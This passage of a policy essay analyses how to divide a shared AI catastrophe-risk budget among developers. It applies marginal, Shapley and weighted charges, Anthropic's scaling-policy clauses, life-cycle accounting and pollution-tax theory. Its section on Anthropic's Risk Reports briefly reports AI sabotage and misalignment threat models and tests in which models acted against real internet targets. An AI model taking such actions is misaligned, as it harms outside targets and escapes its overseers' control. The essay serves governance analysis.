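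The hybrid could work for AI, but the charges would depend on which rivals' decisions the regulator considers still open. If B has published its model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, so the regulator must treat B's 2% as background risk, set aside that much of the budget, and charge A nothing for the misuse risk. If B only sells access to its model, a government could still order it to stop, so the regulator charges A and B 1% each. Each developer therefore has a financial interest in persuading the regulator that the other will never change course.

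## The case for keeping two accounts or mixing the rules

Shapley shares add up to the total risk, but they don't show what one developer's decision would change. When risks overlap, no single charge can do both. So supporters of the mixed position keep a separate figure for each purpose, blend the two figures into one charge, or set the order in which a regulator uses them.

### Two figures for each developer

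Under a two-account rule, the regulator records each developer's absolute risk, meaning some version of its total risk, and checks it against a cap. The regulator separately records the developer's marginal risk and uses it for decisions that affect only that developer.

For the five perfect substitutes, the absolute account would show risk above the budget, and the marginal accounts would show that a filter at one company won't reduce it, so the regulator would have to act on all five at once. In the example of A, B and C, the marginal accounts would show that money for improving a single developer's safeguards should go to C, whose risk no rival duplicates.

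The two-account design works only if exceeding the absolute cap has consequences. If a developer can excuse itself for exceeding the cap because its marginal risk is small, the absolute account only records risk and does not limit it.

### Anthropic's version

The most detailed real example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to still be current. Under its old competitor clause, Anthropic presumed that its added risk would be small, but the new policy has a procedure for making that argument.

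Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, it promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited.

Anthropic has further duties if it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and still justifies going ahead partly by a marginal analysis. It must then publish:

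- what it knows about how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic set up the trust to appoint some of its directors independently of investors.

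These duties make a marginal argument more visible and harder to approve, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may add. OpenAI's competitor clause at least requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The word "unavoidably" also matters, because a rival's risk is unavoidable for Anthropic only if Anthropic has no influence on it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 report, Anthropic itself lists several ways it speeds up other developers. They train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, use Claude in their research and pick up Anthropic's research as it spreads. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the field. A marginal analysis that treats all of the rivals' risk as given would leave out these effects and so understate the risk Anthropic adds.

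### What "absolute" means

Anthropic has defined absolute risk in two ways. The policy defines it as the risk left over after Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under the new policy, defines it as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

The February definition matches none of the measures discussed so far. Suppose Anthropic had a 0.5% chance of a catastrophic accident and four rivals had 3% each, all independent. If all five companies had Anthropic's 0.5% risk, the total would be 2.5%, and Anthropic would report that figure as the absolute risk. The actual total would be 11.9%. Anthropic could therefore correctly report a low absolute risk even though the industry was very dangerous.

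The figure could still work as a cap if every developer had to report it. A developer would pass if an industry made up entirely of its copies would stay within the budget. If independent accidents are the only danger, an industry in which every developer passes must also stay within the budget. The same holds if the only danger is a single kind of misuse for which the models are substitutes. The five perfect substitutes would each report the full 2%, so none could lower its figure by pointing to the other four.

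This test fails when developers pose different dangers. If two companies share a 2% risk of biological misuse and two others share a 2% risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, each company reports 2%, but the total is close to 4%. The regulator would need a separate limit for each danger, and the limits together would have to fit within one budget.

### Three promises about competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic promises how it will act in three situations:

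- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
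- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, Anthropic judged in August that its models could not yet replace its researchers. In one internal test, its best model diagnosed 62.8% of past research problems, and Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace them would score about 85%.

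In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the list omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic faces a strong competitor with worse safeguards and has no significant lead. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead.

The gap follows from the logic of marginal risk. Anthropic promises to delay when it is alone in front and when all its competitors have strong measures, and a counterfactual charge would already be high in both situations. When Anthropic is alone in front, no rival duplicates the danger, so its marginal risk is as large as its standalone risk. When every rival is careful, a careless Anthropic would add a great deal of risk. Anthropic makes no such promise when a careless rival is level with it, which is when its marginal risk is likely to be lowest. A single careless competitor is also enough to release it from the second promise.

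Anthropic makes some commitments that don't depend on what its rivals do. The main one is to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on dangerous requests, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the models. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

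### What the Risk Reports have relied on

Neither the February nor the August report appears to have based its conclusion on a marginal analysis. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by AI systems and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models" and, given this, judged that its work passed a societal cost-benefit test, so it did not need to argue that rivals made its risk redundant.

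The August report covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a system pursues harmful aims of its own, from very low to low. rud.is (2026), a personal blog, attributes the change mainly to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. According to thezvi, Anthropic assessed both absolute and marginal risk and again concluded that its development passed a cost-benefit test.

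The special duties on marginal analysis therefore seem never to have applied. They apply only after Anthropic itself has judged the absolute risk to be "high", which it has not defined numerically. Thezvi would have rated the August misalignment risk as medium, but he acknowledges that nobody has strictly defined the line between low and medium. He reports that Anthropic did give figures for novel biological weapons, and treated a 1 in 50 chance per decade as the high end of the estimates. But that figure seems to describe the danger as a whole, and the policy has no limit to compare it with.

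Outsiders have some evidence that the ratings are less reliable than they look. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In August, Anthropic raised one of its February ratings for biological weapons from very low to low.

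Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February description of its protections therefore did not account for this gap. An absolute account depends on how well a company knows its own systems, and a marginal account also depends on how well it knows its rivals' systems.

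### A disclosed risk is not a cap

Critics mainly object that nothing has to happen when the absolute account is too high. One critic, thezvi, complains that the policy lets Anthropic release a model without passing any gate. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its safety argument is strong. He thinks any substantial increase in capabilities should need approval from the Board and the trust, whether or not marginal analysis played a part.

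In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund compare the new reports with the old commitment to pause. A pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have pushed governments to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that finds the risk unacceptably high while justifying deployment. They note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. External review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The trust can request a review in other cases, but had not done so for the August report.

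Anthropic's answer is again the race argument. One company can't cap a risk that depends on several, so Anthropic won't commit unilaterally to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. It also has an argument about honesty. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky thinks it helps that a Risk Report can't block a release, because its writers then have less reason to shade their conclusions. Under the old policy, a finding of high risk could have forced a pause, so Anthropic had a motive to avoid that finding.

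Williams and Freund largely accept this. They write that Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept the promise and then used the competitor clause, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its added risk was small. They prefer an open admission to either option.

The August report is some evidence for the honesty argument. Thezvi now says he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic revealed several embarrassing failures that it did not have to disclose. But none of those failures led Anthropic to rate any risk above "low". The harder test will come when an honest rating would be "high", because Anthropic would then have to publish the extra disclosures and might need the trust's approval. These consequences are milder than a pause but still give Anthropic a reason to settle on a lower rating.

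The critics are right that Anthropic's absolute account isn't a cap. It can still be useful to a regulator that sets one, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on risks that companies hide.

### One charge with a weight

A second design blends the two figures into a single charge:

charge of developer i = a × standalone risk + (1 − a) × marginal risk

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the standalone charge and a weight of 0 gives the marginal charge. Since the standalone charges overstate the total risk for substitutes and the marginal charges understate it, some weight in between must make the charges add up exactly. To find it, we set the sum of the charges equal to R(N):

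a × (sum of standalone) + (1 − a) × (sum of marginal) = R(N)

a = (R(N) − sum of marginal) / (sum of standalone − sum of marginal)

For the four cases used earlier, this gives:

| Case | Sum of standalone | Sum of marginal | Total risk | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent accidents | 10% | 9.22% | 9.61% | 0.49 |
| Five perfect substitutes | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Five part substitutes | 11% | 1% | 3% | 0.20 |
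| Two complements | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0.50 |

For overlapping risks, the weight on the standalone charges depends on how many developers duplicate one another. If five developers are perfect substitutes, the standalone charges count the same catastrophe five times and the marginal charges omit it, so a weight of one fifth counts it once. If accidents are independent, nearly all the overlap comes from cases in which exactly two developers have accidents. The standalone charges count those cases twice, so the weight is close to a half.

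A weight of 0.2 fits two of the cases exactly and would charge the independent developers 9.38% in total, close to the actual 9.61%, but it works only because there are five developers. With the same weight, two perfect substitutes would be charged 0.8% in total for a 2% risk, ten would be charged 4%, and fifty would be charged 20%. A weight of 0.5 would charge the five partial substitutes 6% in total, twice the actual risk.

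The number of developers in the market isn't enough to set the weight either. Suppose all five developers share a 2% risk of biological misuse, and two of them also share a 2% risk of a cyberattack. The total risk is about 4%, the standalone charges sum to 14% and the marginal charges are close to zero, so the standalone charges need a weight of about 0.29. The charges then add up to the total risk, but the two developers with both dangers are charged 1.14% each and the other three are charged 0.57% each. The Shapley shares would be 1.4% and 0.4%. The weighted rule therefore charges the three developers that pose no cyber risk for part of it.

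If any two of five models are enough to build a weapon, every standalone and marginal charge is zero, so no weighted average of them can add up to the total risk. A fixed weight works in every case only when the market has two developers. A weight of one half then makes the charges add up whether the developers are substitutes or complements, and each charge equals the developer's Shapley share.

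A regulator could instead recalculate the weight every year so that the charges add up to the total risk, R(N). Game theorists call this kind of division a compromise value, because it falls between a lower and an upper bound. For twelve developers, the regulator would need 25 figures: the total, each developer's standalone risk, and the risk without each developer. Shapley shares would need figures for 4,095 groups. But once the regulator had estimated R(N), it could compare that total with the budget directly, so the weight would serve only to divide the total among the developers.

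### A ceiling first, then comparisons

A third design considers total risk first and marginal risk second. The regulator estimates the industry's total risk and compares it with the budget. While the total is under budget, a developer may defend a release by showing that it adds little risk, provided that the total would still fit the budget afterwards. Once the total exceeds the budget, the regulator stops accepting this defense, and all developers must reduce the risk together.

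Suppose the budget is 4% and the five part substitutes carry a total risk of 3%, including a shared 2% misuse risk. A sixth developer of the same kind would add only its own 0.2% accident risk, so the regulator would admit it. The regulator could keep admitting such developers until there were ten and the total reached 4%. It would then refuse the eleventh, although that developer would also add only 0.2%.

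The regulator would then have to look for reductions. The largest does not appear in any marginal account, because no developer could achieve it alone. If all ten developers halved the misuse risk with a common standard for filters, the total would fall to 3% and leave room for five more developers.

Small additions can't accumulate unnoticed under this rule, because the regulator measures each one against the same ceiling. The rule also doesn't force a developer to pay for useless safeguards while the total is tolerable. Its main unfairness is that early developers can leave no room for later ones, unless the regulator reserves some or makes everyone cut back when a newcomer arrives. The regulator also needs one of the other rules to decide how to divide the cuts once the total exceeds the ceiling.

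Anthropic uses the opposite order. Its duties on marginal analysis begin when it judges industry-wide risk to be high, which is when a ceiling-first regulator would stop considering marginal arguments. When absolute risk is low, as in February, Anthropic doesn't need such arguments.

The reversal makes sense given who is deciding. A regulator that finds that the ceiling has been exceeded can order every developer to act, while Anthropic can restrain only itself. The ceiling-first rule, like whole-risk charging, therefore suits a regulator with power over most of the risk.

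Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is close to the ceiling-first design. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, with countries harmonising their standards. The third parties could then reject marginal arguments from every company at once. But to enforce a ceiling on the total risk, they would also need risk estimates, because findings that each argument is adequate can't be added up.

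## What life-cycle assessment shows about choosing between two accounts

Life-cycle assessment adds up the pollution from making, using and disposing of a product. Environmental accountants have distinguished two kinds of assessment since the late 1990s, and they still disagree about when to use each. An attributional assessment estimates what share of existing pollution belongs to the product. A consequential assessment estimates how pollution would change as a result of a decision, usually to make or buy more of the product.

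These definitions follow UNEP's *Global Guidance Principles for Life Cycle Assessment Databases* (2011), known as the Shonan guidance. In an attributional assessment, the assessor traces the flows of materials, energy and services that link a product to the processes that supply it. In theory, attributional assessments of all final products would sum to the total pollution observed worldwide, which is the same as the full allocation property. In a consequential assessment, the assessor counts only the processes whose output changes because of the decision, including those it affects indirectly.

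The attributional account therefore resembles the shared-total position on AI risk, and the consequential account resembles the marginal-risk position. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* illustrates the difference with two circles, each representing all the pollution in the world. In one, the assessor cuts out the slice that belongs to an activity such as driving. In the other, the assessor looks at how the circle changes when someone adds or removes the activity.

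The two accounts also treat the past differently. Schaubroeck (2023), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment for society*, gives the example of a product in a shop. An attributional assessment includes the pollution from making it, but a consequential assessment of the decision to buy it does not, because the purchase can't change pollution that has already been emitted.

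### One electricity grid

Suppose a grid supplies 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity to five users, who take 20 MWh each. Half comes from hydroelectric dams, which we treat as emitting nothing, and half from a gas plant that emits 400 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh, or 20,000 kg in total. An attributional account charges each user the grid's average of 200 kg per MWh, or 4,000 kg, so the five charges sum to the plant's actual emissions.

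The consequential figure for each user depends on which plant would reduce output if that user left. If it is the gas plant, each figure is 20 × 400 = 8,000 kg, and the five figures sum to 40,000 kg, twice the actual emissions. If the dams have surplus water and the gas plant runs at a steady rate, the dams would reduce output instead, and each figure is zero.

Each of these figures is correct for one user leaving while the other four stay. The sums go wrong because the savings change as more users leave:

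| User leaving | Saving if gas cuts back first | Saving if hydro cuts back first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8,000 kg | 0 kg |
| Second | 8,000 kg | 0 kg |
| Third | 4,000 kg | 4,000 kg |
| Fourth | 0 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Fifth | 0 kg | 8,000 kg |
| All five | 20,000 kg | 20,000 kg |

When gas cuts back first, the users are like the two complementary AI models, whose marginal charges summed to twice the total risk. When hydro cuts back first, they are like the five perfect substitutes, whose marginal charges summed to zero. Because the users are identical, each one's Shapley share is 4,000 kg in both cases, the same as its attributional charge.

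The attributional account is the right one for checking whether the grid stays under a limit of, say, 25,000 kg. It is a poor guide for a user who is thinking of leaving, because leaving would save either 8,000 kg or nothing, not the 4,000 kg on that user's account.

### Corn ethanol

The choice between the two accounts has reversed a conclusion in US fuel policy. The Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel suppliers to blend in renewable fuels. To qualify, a fuel must cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% compared with petroleum, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's description of its researchers' work. Most of the ethanol used to meet the standard comes from corn.

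A count of emissions along the supply chain, which is essentially an attributional assessment, favours ethanol over gasoline. In 2008 the standard American model estimated emissions, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel energy, of 24 from growing the corn, 40 from refining it and 71 from burning the ethanol. It then subtracted 62 grams for the carbon that the corn takes from the air. After rounding, the total is 74 grams, 20% less than gasoline's 92.

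In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (2008), Searchinger and eight colleagues objected that this count included the benefit of using land for fuel but left out the harm of taking it away from food. Using a model of world agriculture, they estimated that making an extra 56 billion litres of corn ethanol a year in the United States would take the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland. Corn prices would rise by 40%, American exports would fall, and farmers around the world would plough up another 10.8 million hectares, much of it forest and grassland.

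Clearing that land would release 351 tonnes per hectare on average, or about 3.8 billion tonnes in total. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, this adds 104 grams per megajoule. Ethanol's total rises from 74 to 177 grams, and a 20% saving becomes a 93% increase. On these figures, the fuel would need 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing the land.

The 30-year period is a choice, but spreading the same emissions over 100 years would still add about 31 grams and leave ethanol above gasoline. Searchinger and his colleagues also tested more favourable assumptions, with higher crop yields, half the emissions per cleared hectare and a cleaner production process. Ethanol's savings would still take 34 years to offset the emissions from clearing land.

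Their comparison is not fully consequential because it includes the market's response for ethanol but only the supply-chain figure for gasoline. A complete version would also account for whether each extra litre of ethanol keeps the equivalent amount of gasoline from being burned, since a larger fuel supply may make driving cheaper.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) included land-use change when it assessed corn ethanol in 2010, but its estimate of that effect was much smaller. It put ethanol's emissions 21% below gasoline's, just enough to qualify. In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) studied what American farmers did between 2008 and 2016. When they applied their estimate of the carbon lost from American soils to the EPA's analysis, ethanol's emissions went from 21.4% below gasoline's to at least 24.3% above.

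The US Department of Agriculture's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) disputes the estimate by Lark and colleagues that 4.4 million acres lost 320 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 73 tonnes an acre. According to the department, most of this land had been in a federal scheme that pays farmers to leave fields unplanted, usually for 10 to 15 years. To lose that much, the fields would have had to store 4.85 tonnes an acre in each of 15 years, whereas the department estimates about 0.4. It concedes that some fields had been in the scheme for longer and that other researchers think its figure is too low, but even 30 years of storage would require 2.42 tonnes an acre each year.

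USDA also objects to the baseline. Ethanol had replaced another fuel additive and oil prices had risen, so demand for corn would have grown somewhat even without the Renewable Fuel Standard. So some of the ploughing would have happened anyway, and a consequential assessment of the policy shouldn't include it.

The choice of account changed the answer once, in 2008. After that, the dispute was among consequential estimates. Some were above gasoline's emissions and others below, because researchers disagreed about soil and about what farmers would otherwise have done.

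### What each account is for

Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013), in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, argued that people often misuse attributional results. For example, an assessor finds that a biofuel's share of emissions is 20% lower than gasoline's, and a policymaker concludes that switching to the biofuel will cut emissions by 20%. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the assessor has not estimated the effects of switching. Plevin and colleagues preferred the consequential approach in principle, though they acknowledged that its results are uncertain and depend on the scenario.

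Three letters to the same journal criticised the article. In the title of one, Bruce Dale and Seungdo Kim asked whether the predictions of consequential assessment can be tested in the real world. Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang wrote a separate critique, sarcastically titled *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA*, to which Plevin and colleagues also replied. The critics have a point in the ethanol case, because the disagreement over soil carbon has continued past the policy's first decade.

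Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022) defend attributional assessment more broadly in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*. They point out that people also use assessments to learn, such as which stage of a product's life pollutes most. They also think many critics assume that an act should be judged only by its consequences, when choosing the product with the lowest impact can be a valid basis too. The first argument is convincing, but the second is harder to accept when the choice is meant to reduce emissions. If Searchinger was right, a driver who chose ethanol because of its smaller share of emissions would have made climate change worse.

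Finnveden and colleagues also dispute that attributional figures add up. Assessments of diesel, of a truck and of a waste-collection service that uses the truck may all include the same fuel, so adding them together would overstate the fuel's emissions. Schaubroeck replies that the Shonan rule covers only final products, those that people consume directly, and that the figures add up as long as nobody counts the same fuel twice. Both are right, because attributional figures add up only when everyone follows the same rules about what to include, and Schaubroeck admits that society has not accepted those rules.

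Matthew Brander, who studies carbon accounting at the University of Edinburgh, has argued that organisations need both accounts. They can use attributional inventories to set targets and track emissions against a carbon budget. They should make a consequential assessment before taking a particular action, because an action can shrink an organisation's inventory while raising emissions elsewhere. A company that switched its vans to corn ethanol in 2008 could have recorded a 20% cut in emissions even if the switch led farmers abroad to clear forest.

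### How companies account for electricity

The most widely used rules for corporate emissions come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which calls emissions from purchased electricity "Scope 2". Since 2015 it has asked companies to report two Scope 2 figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure depends on the company's contracts with power producers.

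Both figures are attributional, although companies present the second as the result of something they did. Suppose one of the five users on the grid signs a contract for 20 MWh of the existing hydropower. Its market-based figure falls from 4,000 kg to zero. The other four now share 30 MWh of hydropower and 50 MWh of gas, so each of their figures rises to 5,000 kg. The total is still 20,000 kg because the contract has not changed how much gas the plant burns.

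The Protocol is revising these rules. From October 2025 to the end of January 2026, it consulted on tightening the market-based method. Companies would have to match their clean-power contracts to their consumption hour by hour, and buy from producers whose electricity could plausibly reach them. It also asked for views on a separate consequential method for estimating how a company's electricity projects affect emissions, the approach already used for project carbon credits. It aimed to publish the final Scope 2 standard in 2027, and the revision appears unfinished as of late 2026.

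Hourly matching would rule out some weak claims, such as a company running its offices by day on contracts for wind power generated at night, but it would not turn the market-based figure into a consequential measure. The user with the hydropower contract could pass both new tests if the dams ran in the same hours as its machines, and the plant would still emit 20,000 kg.

Companies have been slow to use consequential methods even for questions that call for them. A GHG Protocol working paper (2023) looked at claims about how a product's emissions compare with those of an alternative. The Protocol had already published a standard with a consequential method, but companies had used only the attributional approach. Their practices also varied widely, mostly for no identifiable reason.

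### What carries over to AI risk

Brander's division of labour applies directly to a shared risk budget. Environmental accountants mostly worry about people treating a share as if it were an effect. An AI company is more likely to make the opposite mistake, by showing that its model has little effect and treating this as evidence that the risk is acceptable.

The two accounts also treat past releases differently. Suppose a developer published a model's weights last year and is now deciding whether to release a successor. A consequential account of the new release leaves out the danger from the old model, which the developer can no longer withdraw. An attributional account keeps charging the developer for that danger, so the risk from a series of small releases still adds up.

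Attributional accounts of AI risk would also need a rule against double counting, like Schaubroeck's rule against counting the same fuel twice. The AI rule would have to cover attacks that involve two companies' models and risk that could be charged to both a supplier and a deployer.

The analogy is weaker on measurement. The 20,000 kg on the grid is known from the amount of gas the plant burns, so anyone can check whether the five users' charges add up to it. Nobody can measure the total probability of an AI catastrophe in this way. A regulator can make its charges add up to an estimate of R(N), but if the estimate is too low by a factor of five, the charges will be too, and checking their sum won't reveal the error.

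Unlike kilograms of pollution, probabilities can also overlap. An accountant can add up each plant's emissions to get the total, but an AI regulator has to estimate how the developers' risks overlap before it has a total to divide.

Finnveden and colleagues note that data for consequential assessments are not widely available and that consequences are difficult to predict, whereas an attributional assessor can work largely from records of what has already happened. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, so both accounts rest on judgments about events that have not occurred, and the attributional account loses much of its practical advantage.

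Consequential estimates of AI risk would be harder to test than those for ethanol. Researchers could observe which fields farmers had ploughed and sample the soil, yet they still disagreed about whether ethanol was better than gasoline. A regulator could observe some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as whether people refused by one model get help from another, but it could not check its estimate of a developer's marginal risk against a count of catastrophes with and without that developer.

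## Whether charges need to add up to give the right incentives

Charges that enforce a cap have to add up, but charges that only encourage care may not need to, for reasons that economists worked out for pollution taxes.

The usual rule for pollution taxes, which comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, is to tax each unit at the damage the last unit causes. Suppose the yearly damage to a river, in dollars, is ten times the square of the tonnes that factories discharge into it. At 100 tonnes the damage is $100,000, and one more tonne would add about $2,000. A tax of $2,000 a tonne therefore raises $200,000, twice the damage. If every tonne did the same $1,000 of damage, a tax of $1,000 a tonne would raise exactly as much as the damage.

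The extra revenue in the first case doesn't weaken the tax, because a factory will prevent its next tonne if that costs less than the tax on it, whatever the factories pay in total. The government can keep the surplus or refund it, as long as the refund doesn't depend on how much each factory discharges. If each further tonne does at least as much damage as the one before and costs less to prevent, there is only one level of pollution at which the damage from the next tonne equals the cost of preventing it, and that level is best for society.

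Economists have debated whether a tax could also raise exactly enough to compensate the victims. *Externalities as Commodities*, a comment in that debate, reports what it calls Trenery Dolbear's "negative conclusion" that a tax per unit of pollution can't be expected both to be efficient and to compensate the victims exactly. The river example shows why, since the last tonne there does more damage than the average one.

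### Damage that levels off

Pigou's rule can fail when damage stops rising. Suppose smoke from a factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. Each tonne of smoke costs the laundry money until it closes, and after that more smoke does it no harm. The tax on the last tonne under Pigou's rule is then zero, so the factory has no reason to cut back, even if less smoke and a working laundry would be better overall.

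In 1972 William Baumol and David Bradford showed that strong enough damage can make an economy's possibilities "non-convex", which roughly means that a society may have to pass through worse outcomes to reach a better one. According to *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter of *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (1988), society may then have to choose among several local optima, and taxes may steer it away from the best one.

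The five perfect substitutes are in this position. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, so their shared 2% risk is an expected loss of $20 billion. Suppose also that a perfect filter would cost each developer $1 billion. The marginal charge in the table is the expected harm that would disappear if one unfiltered developer installed a filter.

| Developers without a filter | Expected harm | Spending on filters | Total cost to society | Marginal charge on each unfiltered developer |
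|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20bn | $0 | $20bn | $0 |
| 4 | $20bn | $1bn | $21bn | $0 |
| 3 | $20bn | $2bn | $22bn | $0 |
| 2 | $20bn | $3bn | $23bn | $0 |
| 1 | $20bn | $4bn | $24bn | $20bn |
| 0 | $0 | $5bn | $5bn | none left |

With no filters, every charge is zero and no developer gains by spending $1 billion to install one. If all five installed filters together, they would spend $5 billion and remove the whole 2% risk. But adding filters one at a time raises the cost to society from $20 billion to $24 billion before the fifth brings it down to $5 billion, so small steps guided by marginal charges never lead to all five having filters.

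The outcome with five filters is also stable. If one developer dropped its filter while the others kept theirs, it would face the full $20 billion. Pigou's rule can therefore keep the industry at the best outcome, but it can't move the industry there from the worst stable one.

A regulator could choose the outcome first and then set a charge that achieves it. Baumol and Oates proposed this kind of approach in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, but for a different reason. Nobody could measure marginal damage well enough to apply Pigou's rule, so they suggested starting from standards of environmental quality that they admitted were somewhat arbitrary. If an AI regulator charged every unfiltered developer $1.1 billion, whatever its rivals did, all five would install filters. Before they did, the charges would total $5.5 billion, a little over a quarter of the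 expected harm, so the charges would work without adding up to that harm.

Dividing the $20 billion among the unfiltered developers would also work. Each would be charged $4 billion and could avoid the charge by installing a $1 billion filter, although that filter alone would make nobody safer. As developers installed filters, the shares of the rest would rise to $5 billion, then $6.67 billion, and so on. Even if the filters cost different amounts, some unfiltered developer would always save money by installing one, as long as all the filters together cost less than $20 billion. The missing filters would then cost less in total than the $20 billion charged to the developers without them, so at least one must cost less than its developer's share.

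This method can waste money when a complete set of filters isn't worth buying. Suppose four filters cost $1 billion each and the fifth costs $30 billion. Four developers would install their filters, the fifth would pay the $20 billion charge instead, and the risk would still be 2%.

### Charging everyone for the total

Sometimes a regulator can measure the total damage but not who caused it. Rain washes fertiliser off many farms into one river, and monitoring every field would cost too much. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1988, proposed charging each farm according to the pollution in the river as a whole:

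payment of farm i = tᵢ × (x − X), plus a fixed penalty kᵢ if x is above X

Here x is the measured pollution and X is the target. The rate tᵢ and the penalty kᵢ can differ between farms. If x is below X, the first part is negative and the farm receives money. The regulator can use either part alone or both. If it uses only the rate and damage rises steadily, the right rate is the damage done by one more unit of pollution in the river.

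Suppose five farms each release 20 tonnes, and each tonne does $100 of damage, so the total damage is $10,000. Under Pigou's rule, each farm would pay $2,000. Under Segerson's charge with a target of zero, each farm would pay the full $10,000, and the regulator would collect $50,000, five times the damage. If one farm prevents a tonne, its own bill falls by $100, the damage avoided, even though nobody can tell which farm did it. No farm can therefore profit by leaving the effort to its neighbours.

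A higher target reduces the bill without changing the incentive. With a target of 100 tonnes, the farms pay nothing if they go on as before. But if the total falls to 90 tonnes, each farm receives $1,000, and the regulator pays $5,000 for an improvement worth $1,000. This happens because each polluter gets credit for the whole reduction, a problem Segerson pointed out.

Later work found other difficulties. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, notes that the charge works only if firms are large enough to see that they affect the total, so it would do little about exhaust fumes from cars. Large payments may also leave an industry with the wrong number of firms. Karp adds that if the regulator raises or lowers the tax rate in response to pollution, firms may cut emissions partly to bring the rate down. If they are patient enough and the rate adjusts quickly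 enough, each firm may end up paying less than it would under a tax on its own emissions.

Hansen (1998) argues in *A Damage Based Tax Mechanism for Regulation of Non-Point Emissions* that Segerson's charge also gives polluters a reason to form coalitions, which make the charge inefficient. If the five farms act together, preventing a tonne saves them a total of $500, so they will pay up to $500 to avoid $100 of damage.

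There are few enough AI developers for Segerson's charge, but for perfect substitutes it leaves the same gap in incentives as Pigou's rule. If the regulator charges each of the five developers $20 billion for the total risk, it collects $100 billion. A developer that installs a filter alone still pays $20 billion, because the total risk hasn't changed. Segerson claimed only that the efficient outcome was a possible equilibrium, and in this case another is that no developer installs a filter.

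Segerson's charge does change what the developers could gain by acting together. Under marginal charges, all five pay nothing whether none or all of them have filters, so an agreement to install filters would only cost them money. Under Segerson's charge, an agreement would save each developer $20 billion and cost it $1 billion. For substitutes, the regulator needs the kind of coalition that makes the charge inefficient for farms, though that coalition would also be willing to overspend.

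### Why an exact division weakens incentives

Segerson could remove the reward for free-riding only by giving up the requirement that payments equal damage. Bengt Holmström had shown why in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When only a team's joint result is visible, no rule that divides that result exactly among the members can give every member the full incentive to work.

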